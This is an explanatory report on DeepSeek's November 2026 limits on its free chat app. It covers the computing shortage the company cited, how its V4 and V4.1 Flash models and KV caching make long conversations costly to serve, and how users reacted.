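# DeepSeek's November 2026 limits on free use and the computing shortage behind them

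## What is DeepSeek, and who uses its models?

In mid-November 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek began to limit use of its free chat app and website, citing a shortage of computing power in notices to users. That same week, one of its models, V4.1 Flash, processed 59.2 trillion tokens for developers on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. This was the most of any model on the service, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026).

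A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. "Bread" is normally one token, while a rarer word such as "breadcrumbing" may take three. AI companies measure their work in tokens, and most also charge by the token.

### The company

DeepSeek is an AI company based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer by training, founded it in July 2023 and still runs it. He made his money through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had set up with two classmates from Zhejiang University, which uses mathematical models to choose its trades. In April 2023, High-Flyer announced a research firm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Three months later it turned that firm into a separate company, DeepSeek, which it continued to own and fund.

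The hedge fund also supplied the hardware. By 2021 Liang was buying GPUs in bulk for an AI project. Companies train and run most AI models on these chips, chiefly Nvidia's. Liang reportedly obtained 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China.

High-Flyer funded DeepSeek for its first years. Venture capital firms held back because they saw little chance of a quick exit, and DeepSeek said in 2024 that it was concentrating on research and had no immediate plans to commercialise its work. Outside investors came in only in 2026. DeepSeek launched its free chatbot in January 2025 along with a model called R1, and by 27 January the app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The launch also caused Nvidia's share price to fall by more than a sixth.

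Unlike most of its American rivals, DeepSeek gives its main models away. It releases them with open weights, which means that others can download the models and run them on their own machines. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. A hospital could use a downloaded model to summarise patients' notes on its own servers, without sending any data to DeepSeek. The recent models carry the very permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone download, modify and run them, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. DeepSeek does not offer its training data on the same terms, so outsiders can use and alter a model but could not rebuild it.

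### Three ways to use the models

Most people know DeepSeek through its free app and website. *DeepSeek产品部！1.3亿人免费用的AI变现模式参考* (财能圈, 2026) cites a count by the research firm QuestMobile of about 130 million monthly users in June 2026. That put DeepSeek third among China's AI apps, behind Doubao with 382 million and Qwen with 167 million. The figure is second-hand, from a self-published commentary. The same data showed that DeepSeek's audience had shrunk by a fifth from the year before. Some users ask an occasional question. Yicai Global reported that others use it to revise papers or keep up role-playing conversations for weeks. DeepSeek had no subscription, so users could not pay for more, and its app carried no advertising.

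Every reply in the app requires inference, which means running a trained model on GPUs to answer a request. Unlike training, which finishes before a model's release, inference continues for as long as people use the model, and each additional user adds to it.

How much inference a reply takes depends partly on the context, which is all the text a model uses when it answers, including the earlier conversation. Suppose someone asks for a week of dinners and then types "no fish on Tuesday". The model can interpret the second message only because the list of dinners is still in its context. A model has no long-term memory of a chat. It has to reread the whole exchange each time the user adds a line, as the Chinese technology outlet 差评 explained in *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026).

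DeepSeek's paying customers use its API, an interface that lets developers' programs send requests to a model, and they pay per token. For example, an online store's help window may send a shopper's question to a model through an API, and the store pays for the request. When V4.1 Flash launched in September 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.60 per million tokens of output outside its busiest hours (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). At those rates, summarizing a 100,000-token document, about the length of a novel, in 1,000 tokens would cost 1.6 cents. Prices double in busy hours. Input costs a fiftieth as much if DeepSeek has recently processed it and can reuse the stored results.

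Although the API is cheap, it brings in almost all of DeepSeek's revenue, according to 财能圈. On 13 November, two days before users began to report the new limits, DeepSeek opened the app's web search, file reading and voice features to API customers. A developer could now build a near-exact copy of the app, according to 南方都市报's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026). For someone who only wants to chat, though, the API is a poor substitute for the app. It involves separate billing and third-party software that the user has to set up, as 冀 pointed out in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026).

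Many of the programs that call the API are agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools as it goes. An agent asked to book a train might look up the timetable, compare fares, check the user's calendar, find a clash and start again with a later train. At each step it rereads its context, which includes the instructions and everything it has found so far. Programming is the main commercial use. DeepSeek (2026) advertised, when it released its V4 models in April 2026, that they worked with the coding agents Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode, and that its own staff already used V4 for such work.

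The remaining way to use a DeepSeek model is through another company. Because the weights are open, other companies can run copies on their own machines for customers to use. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide for customers of the American cloud company Vultr, gives the command that starts the model on four Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia also hosts a copy, and notes in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* that it neither owns nor developed the model. In October 2026 DeepSeek made such copies easier to run by releasing DeepInfer, the software behind its own large-scale services. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reports that DeepInfer works with both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips.

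In practice, the models are far too big for an individual to do the same at home. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a set of instructions for users of a popular free program for running language models, shows that most of that model's parameters take up four bits each. At that rate, 552 billion parameters fill about 276 gigabytes of memory, and a good gaming card has perhaps 32. DeepSeek (2026) plainly had larger users in mind when it ended its September announcement with an invitation to anyone planning a deployment on 2,000 GPUs.

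These routes affect the November 2026 shortage differently. The free app and DeepSeek's own API both use DeepSeek's computing power, but only the API earns the company money. A question sent to Vultr's copy runs on Vultr's chips and costs DeepSeek nothing.

### From V4 to V4.1 Flash

The models behind this traffic belong to the V4 family, which DeepSeek released in preview on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) called it long-awaited. The family had two models, V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4 Flash with 284 billion, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

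V4 Pro and V4 Flash are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. V4 Flash uses six of its 256 experts for each token. A model's total number of parameters determines how much memory it occupies, while the number active for each token roughly determines how much computing that token takes. V4 Pro activates only 49 billion parameters per token and V4 Flash only 13 billion, which is why a company can serve such large models at low prices.

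Both models accept a context of up to one million tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that is about 750,000 English words, more than *War and Peace*. DeepSeek made this context length the default across all its official services. It could do this because V4 needs much less computation to handle long texts than its predecessor, V3.2. With a million tokens in the context, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation V3.2 needed for each new token, and V4 Flash needs 10%.

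DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4*, acknowledged that V4 Pro, at its highest setting, trailed the leading closed models in reasoning by about three to six months. V4 Flash knew fewer facts than V4 Pro and did worse on the hardest agent tasks, but nearly matched it in reasoning when it had more tokens to think with. DeepSeek published the official V4 Flash on 31 July, with the same architecture and a new round of fine-tuning, and independent tests placed it above the V4 Pro preview, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. The official V4 Pro followed on 13 August and was the flagship for a month. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) described its agent abilities as greatly improved.

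DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash on 10 September. Caixin's *China’s DeepSeek Launches Smaller, Faster AI Model* (2026) reported that day that it had 552 billion parameters, and the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives the same number for the main network. The report lists another 196 billion parameters in Engram, a kind of built-in reference memory of which the model uses only a small part at a time. V4.1 Flash is about a third the size of V4 Pro but nearly twice as large as the V4 Flash it replaced.

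Most of the improvement comes from using less computing to process input. Agents take in far more text than they produce. An agent repairing a program, for example, may load dozens of files to change three lines. DeepSeek redesigned the network around that imbalance. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and V4.1 Flash has 40. Most input tokens go through only the first 20, and the upper 20 take what they need from the result. Each output token goes through all 40. The model therefore activates 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token, which cuts the computing needed to process a prompt by nearly half.

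DeepSeek also shrank the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read so that it doesn't have to compute them again. For text of the same length, V4.1 Flash's cache needs a quarter as much of the GPUs' fast memory as V4 Flash's did, and an eighth as much longer-term storage. V4.1 Flash also accepts images, which the V4 preview could not.

DeepSeek's researchers report that the model matches the leading closed models on several standard tests of agents and gets better results than V4 Pro at a fraction of the cost. They concede gaps on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge and on work with images. Outside assessments were slightly less favorable. The Next Web rated it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on coding but behind on hard reasoning, and the early third-party evidence that Franzen gathered pointed to very good value for money more than to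 a clear lead in intelligence. The researchers' claim that the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks is hard to assess because it depends entirely on which tasks one counts.

DeepSeek was confident enough in V4.1 Flash to replace its older models with it. It withdrew V4 Flash immediately and announced that from 14 September, V4.1 Flash would also answer all API requests for V4 Pro, at the lower Flash price, until V4.1 Pro was ready. The company said V4.1 Flash let it serve more users at a lower cost. Nine weeks later, it began limiting free users.

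DeepSeek (2026) released an updated version, V4.1-Flash-1017, on its website, app and API on 17 October and published the weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026), it is better at reasoning, programming, agent tasks and interpreting images. vLLM classes it as a minor update, and the model's size did not change. It finishes tasks faster and with shorter outputs, so customers use fewer tokens and whoever runs the model needs less computing power for inference. This is the version that led OpenRouter's ranking in the week to 15 November.

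## What changed for free users in November 2026?

On the afternoon of Sunday 15 November, the last day of that record week on OpenRouter, some users of DeepSeek's phone app could not continue conversations from a few days earlier. In a pop-up, DeepSeek blamed insufficient computing power and suggested exporting the conversation to another app, according to *梁文锋越过聊天框* (2026) by 字母榜, a Chinese outlet that covers technology companies.

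*算力承压* (2026), published late on Monday morning by the news site IT之家 (IT Home), was one of the first reports and listed three changes to the app and website. DeepSeek had closed long conversations that had been idle for more than seven days, cut the maximum length of a single input to about 40,000 characters, and set a daily usage quota. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) reported the news in English a few hours later. The quota trended on the social network Weibo the same day.

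DeepSeek did not announce these changes, publish any rules or say when it would lift the limits. Almost everything outsiders know comes from screenshots of the notices, users' accounts of when they appeared and a few tests by journalists, and these accounts don't fully agree.

### Old conversations

Many of the users who posted the notice saw a cutoff of seven days without activity, but others saw 72 hours. In the 72-hour version of the notice, long conversations were "temporarily unavailable", while in the seven-day version DeepSeek no longer supported them. DeepSeek may have changed the rule during the first day, or applied different rules to different people.

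Enforcement was also uneven. 施言 (2026) reported on 17 November in *DeepSeek旧长对话被限额无法继续 聊天记录迁移工具汇总* that the newsroom of the Chinese portal ifeng could still continue one of its own conversations from January 2025, and that the model still answered from the earlier context. Perhaps that conversation was too short to count as long, or someone had used it recently. DeepSeek had not said whether a conversation's length or the account's activity made a difference.

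Users who lost a conversation could still read and download it, but they could not get another reply. 施言 describes how some wanted the model to summarise the old conversation so that they could paste the summary into a new one. They could not do this because the summary would itself have been a reply. Another user downloaded the full history, found it too long for a new service to take in at once, and had other models condense it piece by piece.

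Commentators suspected that DeepSeek singled out idle conversations because it had already deleted their stored results, which reduce the computing needed to continue a conversation. The company did not confirm this.

### Shorter inputs and a daily quota

Forty thousand Chinese characters are roughly equivalent to 25,000 English words, a little less than the length of *Animal Farm*. Many people paste in that much text, though few type it. A Chinese character usually takes up one token or less, so a single message could now fill at most about 4% of the model's million-token context.

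Uploaded files had a tighter limit, which most lists of the changes left out. When the technology outlet 智东西 gave the app Anthropic's 430-page share prospectus, DeepSeek replied that it could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens because it lacked computing power. It actually read ten pages, according to 智东西's *DeepSeek长对话受限，网友喊话梁文锋* (2026).

The 40,000-character cap in the notices applied to the length of one input, and a conversation could grow well beyond that over many messages. One user quoted by 字母榜 reached 148,000 characters in a single conversation before the app refused to go on. A long report would still fit if the user pasted it in parts, though each part would also count towards the day's use. Some commentators overstated the cap's effect. An employee of a Shanghai start-up that builds agents told the business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 (21st Century Business Herald) that the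 cap applied to the context of each exchange. The newspaper's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026) reported that, on that reading, the free chat could no longer translate a report or check a complete set of code.

The daily allowance is the least certain detail. Users who ran out saw a notice that the servers were busy and that they had reached their limit. Some saw it after less than two hours. A Reddit user who normally sent about 100 messages a day was locked out for nearly 24 hours after sending 20, according to 字母榜's *梁文锋“量化”聊天* (2026). Other people noticed hardly any change. 差评 thought that someone who asked about ten questions a day would not notice the limit.

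爱范儿's *告别“服务器繁忙”与长对话限制，这几招让你继续畅用DeepSeek* (2026), a guide to getting round the limits, describes the quota as a cap on the number of exchanges, which resets the next day. A fixed message limit would not easily explain why one person ran out after 20 messages while others carried on. The difference would make sense if the quota measured computing use, since 20 messages at the end of a very long conversation can take more computing than 100 short questions, or if it shrank when the servers were busy. DeepSeek gave no figure for the quota, in messages or any other unit.

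### The paid way round

None of these limits applied to the API, which has its own limits on requests, as 冀 noted. Chat users could move to the API through Chat Demo, a ready-made chat page that DeepSeek had released on 13 November, when it opened the app's features to developers. Anyone can use the page with an API key, the password that links requests to a paying account. Chat Demo can import a user's history from the DeepSeek app and continue the old conversations.

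Users soon shared the method on Reddit, which was to pay $2 into an API account, create a key, open Chat Demo and import the history. 施言 warned that the import overwrites any conversations already in Chat Demo. DeepSeek Harness, the company's agent software, gained an experimental import function on the same day.

DeepSeek still processed very long conversations, but only for people who paid for the tokens. A user could therefore spend a few cents to continue a month-old conversation that was too long for the free app.

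### What DeepSeek gave as the reason

DeepSeek gave only brief reasons in its notices: "insufficient computing power" for the limits on old conversations and file reading, and busy servers for the daily quota. The quoted notices contain nothing about paying customers.

The idea that DeepSeek was saving its chips for those customers came from outsiders. Someone in the industry told Yicai Global that the company might have to make trade-offs between model training, the paid API and free chat, and that limiting free users would help it control token consumption. 差评 argued that in DeepSeek's place it too would restrict free users first, to protect the service that API customers pay for. 21世纪经济报道 suggested that leading open-model companies that are short of computing power might gradually give up free users.

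The best evidence for this view is that DeepSeek did not extend the limits to its API. This shows whose use was cut, but not where the saved computing power went. DeepSeek might have set the same limits if free use had outgrown a fixed share of its machines, or if training the next model had taken more of them. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026), a column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, describes the purpose as preserving scarce computing power, and the notices give little more detail than that.

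凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek被曝收紧App及网页端额度* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's status page listed every service as working normally on 16 November, when users were posting the notices. That is consistent with limits on use, because a status page records failures and companies set quotas partly to prevent them. DeepSeek had reason to do so after several outages since the start of October.

### Were these DeepSeek's first limits on free users?

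DeepSeek had already restricted free users in May 2026, when it limited how often they could repeat a request within a short period and stopped them from uploading files in expert mode, one of the app's settings. The newspaper 21世纪经济报道 reported these limits in an article whose headline said DeepSeek was restricting free users for the first time since its founding.

The newspaper played down the May restrictions because they had a narrower target. It said DeepSeek was then testing ways to stop heavy users from connecting the free chat to programs on their own computers, which gave them for free what API customers paid for. That distinction is fair for the cap on repeated requests, which an ordinary user would seldom reach. It is weaker for file uploads, because the May restrictions stopped everyone from uploading files in expert mode, including a student who wanted to discuss a PDF.

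The headline is wrong as it stands. The November limits were the first to restrict ordinary conversation, and the first for which the reports mention a shortage of computing power as the stated reason. An earlier shortage affected paying API customers. 差评 recalled that in February 2025, soon after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, the company stopped accepting new payments into API accounts because its servers could not keep up.

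Limits on free chat were already normal elsewhere. OpenAI and xAI, the company behind Grok, had capped free users' messages since at least 2025, according to 21世纪经济报道. The newspaper adds that in 2026 these services began to tie free use to server load. At busy times they may cut a free user's conversation short, or quietly reduce how much of it the model takes into account. The newspaper gives no source for the second practice, which users would find hard to detect. In May 2026 Google changed the limits on its Gemini app so that complex tasks and long inputs use up more of a user's allowance, 字母榜 reported.

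By these standards DeepSeek's daily quota was unremarkable. Its treatment of old conversations was harsher, because people lost the use of what they had already built up. DeepSeek also had nothing to sell users in the app. 字母榜 observed that it gave them advice on how to leave when they ran out of free messages, while other chatbots usually show a button for buying a membership.

### Who was hurt, and how they reacted

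The limits most affected people who kept one conversation going for a long time, such as the role-players and the people revising papers. 冀 also mentions users who organised long documents, and 差评 adds people who had stored medical case notes, material for postgraduate entrance exams or business templates in their chats. Some novelists who had built up 400,000 or 500,000 characters of story and character notes stopped writing for a few days and came back to find the conversation closed.

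For many of these people, a new conversation was a poor replacement. Someone who had spent a week editing an article with the model would have to tell it again which phrases to avoid and which paragraphs were final.

The strongest reactions came from users who treated the model as a companion or a partner in a story. One compared the interruption to a breakup. 智东西 explains that the rule about idle conversations affected even those who use DeepSeek every day, because they often run several stories in separate conversations and may leave one alone for more than a week. In the most serious case 差评 describes, a caller to a government hotline threatened self-harm unless DeepSeek fixed the service, and police went to check on the caller.

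Other users took the company's side. 差评 counted reviews in Apple's Chinese app store for the first four days of the limits and found 1,042 new one-star ratings and 1,136 new five-star ones. Some of the five-star reviewers wrote that the people complaining had been wasting computing power, and that DeepSeek should get on with its research. The count reflects how heated the argument was, but not what most of the app's users thought, since very few of them wrote a review.

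Many of the angry users wanted to pay. 差评 estimated that users asked for a VIP membership in roughly one in ten negative reviews. People made the same request under DeepSeek's social media posts, suggesting monthly, quarterly or annual plans. A few replied that money would not solve a shortage of chips.

差评 agreed with them and added that a flat monthly fee attracts the customers who use the most. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because subscribers used it more than expected. Anthropic announced weekly caps on its paid Claude plans that July. One customer on a $200 plan had used 11 billion tokens, worth about $35,000 at API prices. A DeepSeek membership would probably have needed limits too, and its heaviest users might still have run out.

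### Signs of a paid plan

Speculation about a paid membership had begun before the limits. On 13 November a developer looked through the code of DeepSeek's chat website, which any visitor's browser can display, and found a system for managing quotas. IT之家's *DeepSeek前端代码出现“额度耗尽”提示，开发者猜测将首次推出C端付费方案* (2026) described it the next morning. The page checked the user's remaining quota for each model every five minutes and included a banner to show when the quota ran out. Two days later users were seeing such a message.

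The code was much weaker evidence of a plan to charge. IT之家 connected it with a "Coding Plan", a name several Chinese AI companies use for monthly packages for programmers, and reported that some users expected the plan to launch with the V4.1 Pro model. Yicai Global also wrote that the code contained information about such a plan, but 字母榜 treats the plan as the community's guess. A user who went through the code line by line found no prices, no way to subscribe and no link to a payment system. The word "upgrade" appeared only in a prompt to refresh the page when a new version of the site was available. Even if DeepSeek had introduced a coding plan, it might not have helped novelists and role-players much.

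On 26 November, DeepSeek added a price display to the free chat. An icon under each reply now opens a breakdown of the tokens used and what the exchange would have cost through the API. A second display shows how full the conversation's context is. 潮新闻's *DeepSeek悄然上线资费查询功能，免费午餐要结束了？* (2026) describes a test exchange priced at less than two fen, or about a third of a US cent. Industry observers told the news service that DeepSeek was getting users accustomed to the idea of paying. The company gave no clear answer on whether it would charge.

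The observers may be right, but a price display is useful to a company with too few chips even if it never charges anyone. It gives heavy users a reason to start a new conversation or wait for a quieter hour, when the listed price halves. If DeepSeek is preparing to charge, the display would suit payment by use, as on the API, better than a flat monthly fee, because subscribers paying a flat fee would see amounts they did not owe. 字母榜 recalled that the programming tool Cursor removed a similar display in July 2026 because the dollar figures confused its subscribers.

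On 28 November the chat was still free and had no paid membership. 字母榜 tested the new display by greeting the model. The greeting cost 0.000156 yuan at the off-peak rate, or about two thousandths of a US cent. The same greeting after a hundred exchanges could cost more because the context would be longer.

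## Why do long conversations cost more to serve?

A language model has to process the whole chat again whenever the user adds a message, so each message involves more text than the one before. The cost depends mainly on whether the servers still hold the results of processing the earlier text.

### Reading and writing

Inference has two steps. During prefill, the model processes the context, including the new message. During decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, adding each token to the context before generating the next. If someone pastes in a lease and asks whether it allows pets, the model processes the lease and the question during prefill and writes the answer during decode.

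Both steps rely on attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it. The better a key matches, the more of that earlier token's value the model mixes into the current token's result. In "The soup was too salty, so I threw it out", the query for "it" should match the key for "soup".

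Prefill demands a lot of computation. The whole input is available at the start, so a GPU can process thousands of tokens at once and keep its arithmetic units busy. The work also grows faster than the text because ordinary attention compares pairs of tokens. Doubling the input from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens raises the number of pairs from about 5 billion to about 20 billion.

Decode is limited mainly by memory. To write one token, a GPU has to fetch the model's active parameters and the keys and values of the whole context, and it does only a few calculations with each number it fetches, so much of its computing capacity sits idle while the data arrives. Companies use more of that capacity by writing replies for many users at once, with the same parameters serving several of them. But each conversation needs its own keys and values, so one very long conversation can fill memory that would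 have held dozens of short ones.

DeepSeek runs the two steps separately, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, so it can add machines for one without adding them for the other.

### The cost of rereading everything

Suppose that each turn, meaning a message and its reply, adds *t* tokens to a conversation. If the model had to process the entire conversation at every turn, it would process *t* tokens in the first turn, 2*t* in the second and so on. After *n* turns the total would be:

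*t* + 2*t* + … + *nt* = *t* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

With 1,000 tokens per turn and 100 turns, that is 5.05 million tokens of processing for a conversation only 100,000 tokens long.

| Turns | Length of the conversation (tokens) | Total processed if the model rereads everything (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 55,000 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 1,275,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 5,050,000 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 20,100,000 |

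A conversation twice as long takes about four times as much processing. The table understates the difference because it counts tokens but not the comparisons each token needs, which increase as the conversation grows.

### What the KV cache saves, and what it takes up

Nearly all of this work is repetition. In attention, later tokens don't affect earlier ones, so a token's keys and values stay the same as the conversation grows. The server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. With a complete cache, the model in the example processes only the 1,000 new tokens at each turn, which reduces the total for 100 turns from 5.05 million tokens to 100,000.

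The saving costs memory. For ordinary attention, the size of the cache in bytes is:

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of the lists of numbers it uses.

*DeepSeek-V4* takes as its baseline a common configuration with eight KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number. In a model with 43 layers, the number in V4 Flash, this configuration needs about 176 kilobytes of memory per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would need 17.6 gigabytes. One of a million tokens would need 176 gigabytes, more than two 80-gigabyte GPUs could hold even without the model itself.

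### How V4 and V4.1 Flash shrink the cache

DeepSeek addressed this problem in V4 by storing fewer entries and reading only some of them. Most of the model's layers alternate between two designs. In the first, compressed sparse attention, the model merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A small component called the indexer then scores the entries against the current token, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones. V4 Flash uses 512 entries and V4 Pro uses 1,024, chosen from 250,000 when the context is a million tokens long.

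Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens then become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them.

Merging loses detail, and recent words usually matter most for predicting the next one. The model therefore also attends to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, in a "sliding window" that moves forward as the text grows.

DeepSeek also stores most of the numbers in one byte instead of two. At a million tokens, V4 Pro's cache is 10% of the size of its predecessor V3.2's, and V4 Flash's is 7%. DeepSeek estimates that the V4 cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in the ordinary configuration above, which would reduce the 176 gigabytes to around 3.5.

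V4.1 Flash goes further by sharing entries between layers. Of its 40 layers, 38 attend to the whole context, but only four of them create cache entries, and the other 34 reuse those. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. DeepSeek now stores most of the numbers in an entry in about four bits each, so an entry takes up 356 bytes. The cache therefore needs 890 bytes per token, a 437th of what DeepSeek's first model needed. A million-token context takes up less than one gigabyte, plus a small fixed amount for the sliding window.

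The amount of computing per written token has also become almost independent of context length. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, V4.1 Flash needs only a quarter more computing for each token of its reply. As long as the cache exists, a message late in a long conversation therefore takes little more computing than an early one. It takes much more when the cache is gone and the model has to read the whole conversation again.

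### Caching on disk

GPU memory is too scarce to hold the cache of every conversation that somebody might resume. In August 2024 DeepSeek began saving its API customers' caches to disk, which is slower but far cheaper. DeepSeek (2024) reported that, for a 128,000-token prompt that mostly repeated earlier text, the cache cut the wait for the first token of the reply from 13 seconds to half a second. The company recommended the feature for role-play with detailed characters and many turns, among other uses.

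The stored results are valid only for text that is identical from the first token. DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, a guide for API customers, explains that the system saves the cache after each user message and each reply. The next message normally comes with the whole earlier exchange in front of it, so the model can continue from where it stopped. If a user edits the tenth message of a hundred, the model has to reprocess everything from the edit onwards, because the later keys and values depended on the old wording.

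Other companies have measured similar gains. LMSYS's *SGLang HiCache* (2025) presents a caching system for SGLang, a free program for running language models. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, tested it on real requests to DeepSeek's R1 model. When the cache held the text, the wait for the first token was 84% shorter on average than with full recomputation. Novita AI, which rents out computing power, used the system with DeepSeek's 3FS storage system for a coding agent running on another company's model, Qwen3-Coder. The share of input read from the cache rose from 40% to 80%, and Novita's servers then handled twice as much work. Novita's result is more relevant to a shortage because it concerns how many people the same chips can serve.

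### Returning to an old conversation

What happens when a user returns to a chat depends on how long they have been away. A novelist's chat of 200,000 Chinese characters would contain roughly 120,000 tokens, since DeepSeek's guide to counting tokens, *Token 用量计算*, puts a Chinese character at about 0.6 tokens. V4.1 Flash's cache for that chat would take up about 107 megabytes.

DeepSeek keeps the sliding-window part of the cache in the servers' main memory, but only for minutes. If the novelist replies within a few minutes, the whole cache is still available and the model processes only the new message. If the novelist returns the next morning, the model recomputes the sliding-window part approximately from the last 128 tokens, and the servers load the rest of the cache from disk. DeepSeek found that this approximation hardly affected the quality of the replies.

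Once DeepSeek deletes the copy on disk, the model has to reprocess all 120,000 tokens before it can answer, even if the new message is a single word. That is nearly a thousand times as many tokens as it had to reprocess the morning after, when the copy was still on disk.

差评's article on the limits similarly estimated that one "hello" in an idle chat of 200,000 characters puts as much load on DeepSeek's servers as 15 to more than 40 normal turns in the same chat. This is plausible, because V4.1 Flash activates half as many parameters for an input token as for an output token, so reading the chat's roughly 120,000 tokens takes about as many operations as writing 60,000. The estimate would fit turns of 1,500 to 4,000 output tokens, which is long for a chat reply but reasonable if the model writes out its reasoning first. The difference in GPU time is probably smaller, because GPUs work more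 efficiently during prefill than during decode.

The model also has to reread the conversation only once. After the "hello", the server has a fresh cache, so the next message takes little computing again. An API customer would pay less than two US cents for the rereading at the off-peak price.

### How long does the cache last?

DeepSeek's guide for API customers says that the system automatically clears unused caches, usually within a few hours to a few days. The technical report on V4.1 Flash, however, says that the main part of the cache is guaranteed to last at least 72 hours.

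Some users saw the same figure, 72 hours, in the notices that closed their conversations. It would make sense for DeepSeek to stop accepting messages once it no longer guarantees the cache, but the match could be a coincidence. The cache explains the seven-day cut-off that other users saw less well, because a chat that has been idle for five days may already have lost its cache, and its owner could still continue it at full cost to DeepSeek.

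DeepSeek has not confirmed that the limits have anything to do with its caches, or said whether it keeps the free app's caches for as long as those of API customers. The technical documents establish that reviving an old conversation can be expensive, but it is an inference that DeepSeek closed such conversations for this reason.

### What each limit saves

On this explanation, the inactivity cut-off saves DeepSeek from having to reread long conversations whose caches have expired. This would also explain the word "long" in the notices, since rereading a forgotten chat of 2,000 tokens takes almost no computing. The start-up employee who spoke to 21世纪经济报道 gave much the same reason, saying the cut-off was meant to make people less likely to reactivate old conversations, so that the model has to process long contexts less often.

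The 40,000-character cap on single inputs limits how much new text can arrive at once. At DeepSeek's own conversion rate, 40,000 Chinese characters are about 24,000 tokens, or 2.4% of the million-token context. English letters use fewer tokens, about 0.3 each, so the same number of English characters is about 12,000 tokens, or 1.2%. Newly pasted text is not in the cache, so the model has to process every token. One message that filled the whole context would take at least as much prefill as 41 messages of 40,000 Chinese characters.

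The cap also blocks an obvious way around the cut-off. Without it, the novelist could export the old chat and paste all 200,000 characters into a new one, causing the rereading that DeepSeek seems to want to avoid. The cap spreads that transfer over at least five messages, so the model still reads the same amount of text, but not all at once.

Of the three limits, only the quota caps how much one person can use in a day. Somebody who asks 200 short questions in fresh chats never reaches the other two, yet every answer requires decode and occupies GPU memory while the model writes it. The quota reduces this load as well as the computation needed for reading.

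If the quota measures computing, 20 messages at the end of a long chat should not use up much more of it than 20 at the beginning, as long as the cache lasts. The length of the conversations alone would therefore not explain why one Reddit user ran out after 20 messages, unless the messages themselves were long or the caches had been lost.

### Would deleting idle caches have been enough?

南方都市报 explained the cut-off differently. According to an unnamed analysis it cited, idle conversations keep occupying scarce GPU memory, and DeepSeek wanted to reclaim that memory for active users.

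That doesn't fit well with DeepSeek's description of its system. The long-lived part of the cache is stored on disk, so it takes no GPU memory. DeepSeek can also delete a cache without closing the conversation, and was doing so automatically by 2024. If the aim had been to free storage, it could have deleted the caches sooner and left people's chats open.

Deleting caches sooner would have freed some storage but made a shortage of computing power worse, because the model has more to reread if a user comes back. Disk space for the free chats alone should not have been a great obstacle to keeping caches longer. If each of the app's roughly 130 million monthly users had one conversation as long as the novelist's, the caches would take up about 14 petabytes, which fits on fewer than 500 drives of 30 terabytes. Most users' conversations are much shorter. But the same disks may also have to hold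 the caches of API customers, whose agents process far more text. DeepSeek's researchers name disk capacity and the speed of moving data among the main obstacles to lower costs.

The cut-off also probably did not save much computing by itself. DeepSeek has published no figures on how often people return to old chats. If one user in a hundred revived a conversation of 120,000 tokens each month, the model would reprocess 156 billion tokens a month. Developers on OpenRouter put 59.2 trillion tokens through V4.1 Flash in one week, several hundred times that monthly amount. The OpenRouter total includes cached input, which takes much less computing to process, and it does not measure the load on DeepSeek's own machines. Even so, the cut-off could only have made a large difference if people revived long chats far more often than this, or did so when the servers were already full.

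DeepSeek could have left the old conversations open and counted the first message after a long break according to the computing it required, perhaps as 15 to 40 ordinary messages. The novelist would have used up much of a day's allowance but kept the book. This would require a quota that measures computing, not just the number of messages.

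## What does first place on OpenRouter measure?

First place means that developers using OpenRouter sent more tokens through V4.1-Flash-1017 that week than through any other model. Reports of the November limits often mentioned the record alongside DeepSeek's shortage, but OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic, and most of what it counts is text that agents send repeatedly.

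### How OpenRouter works

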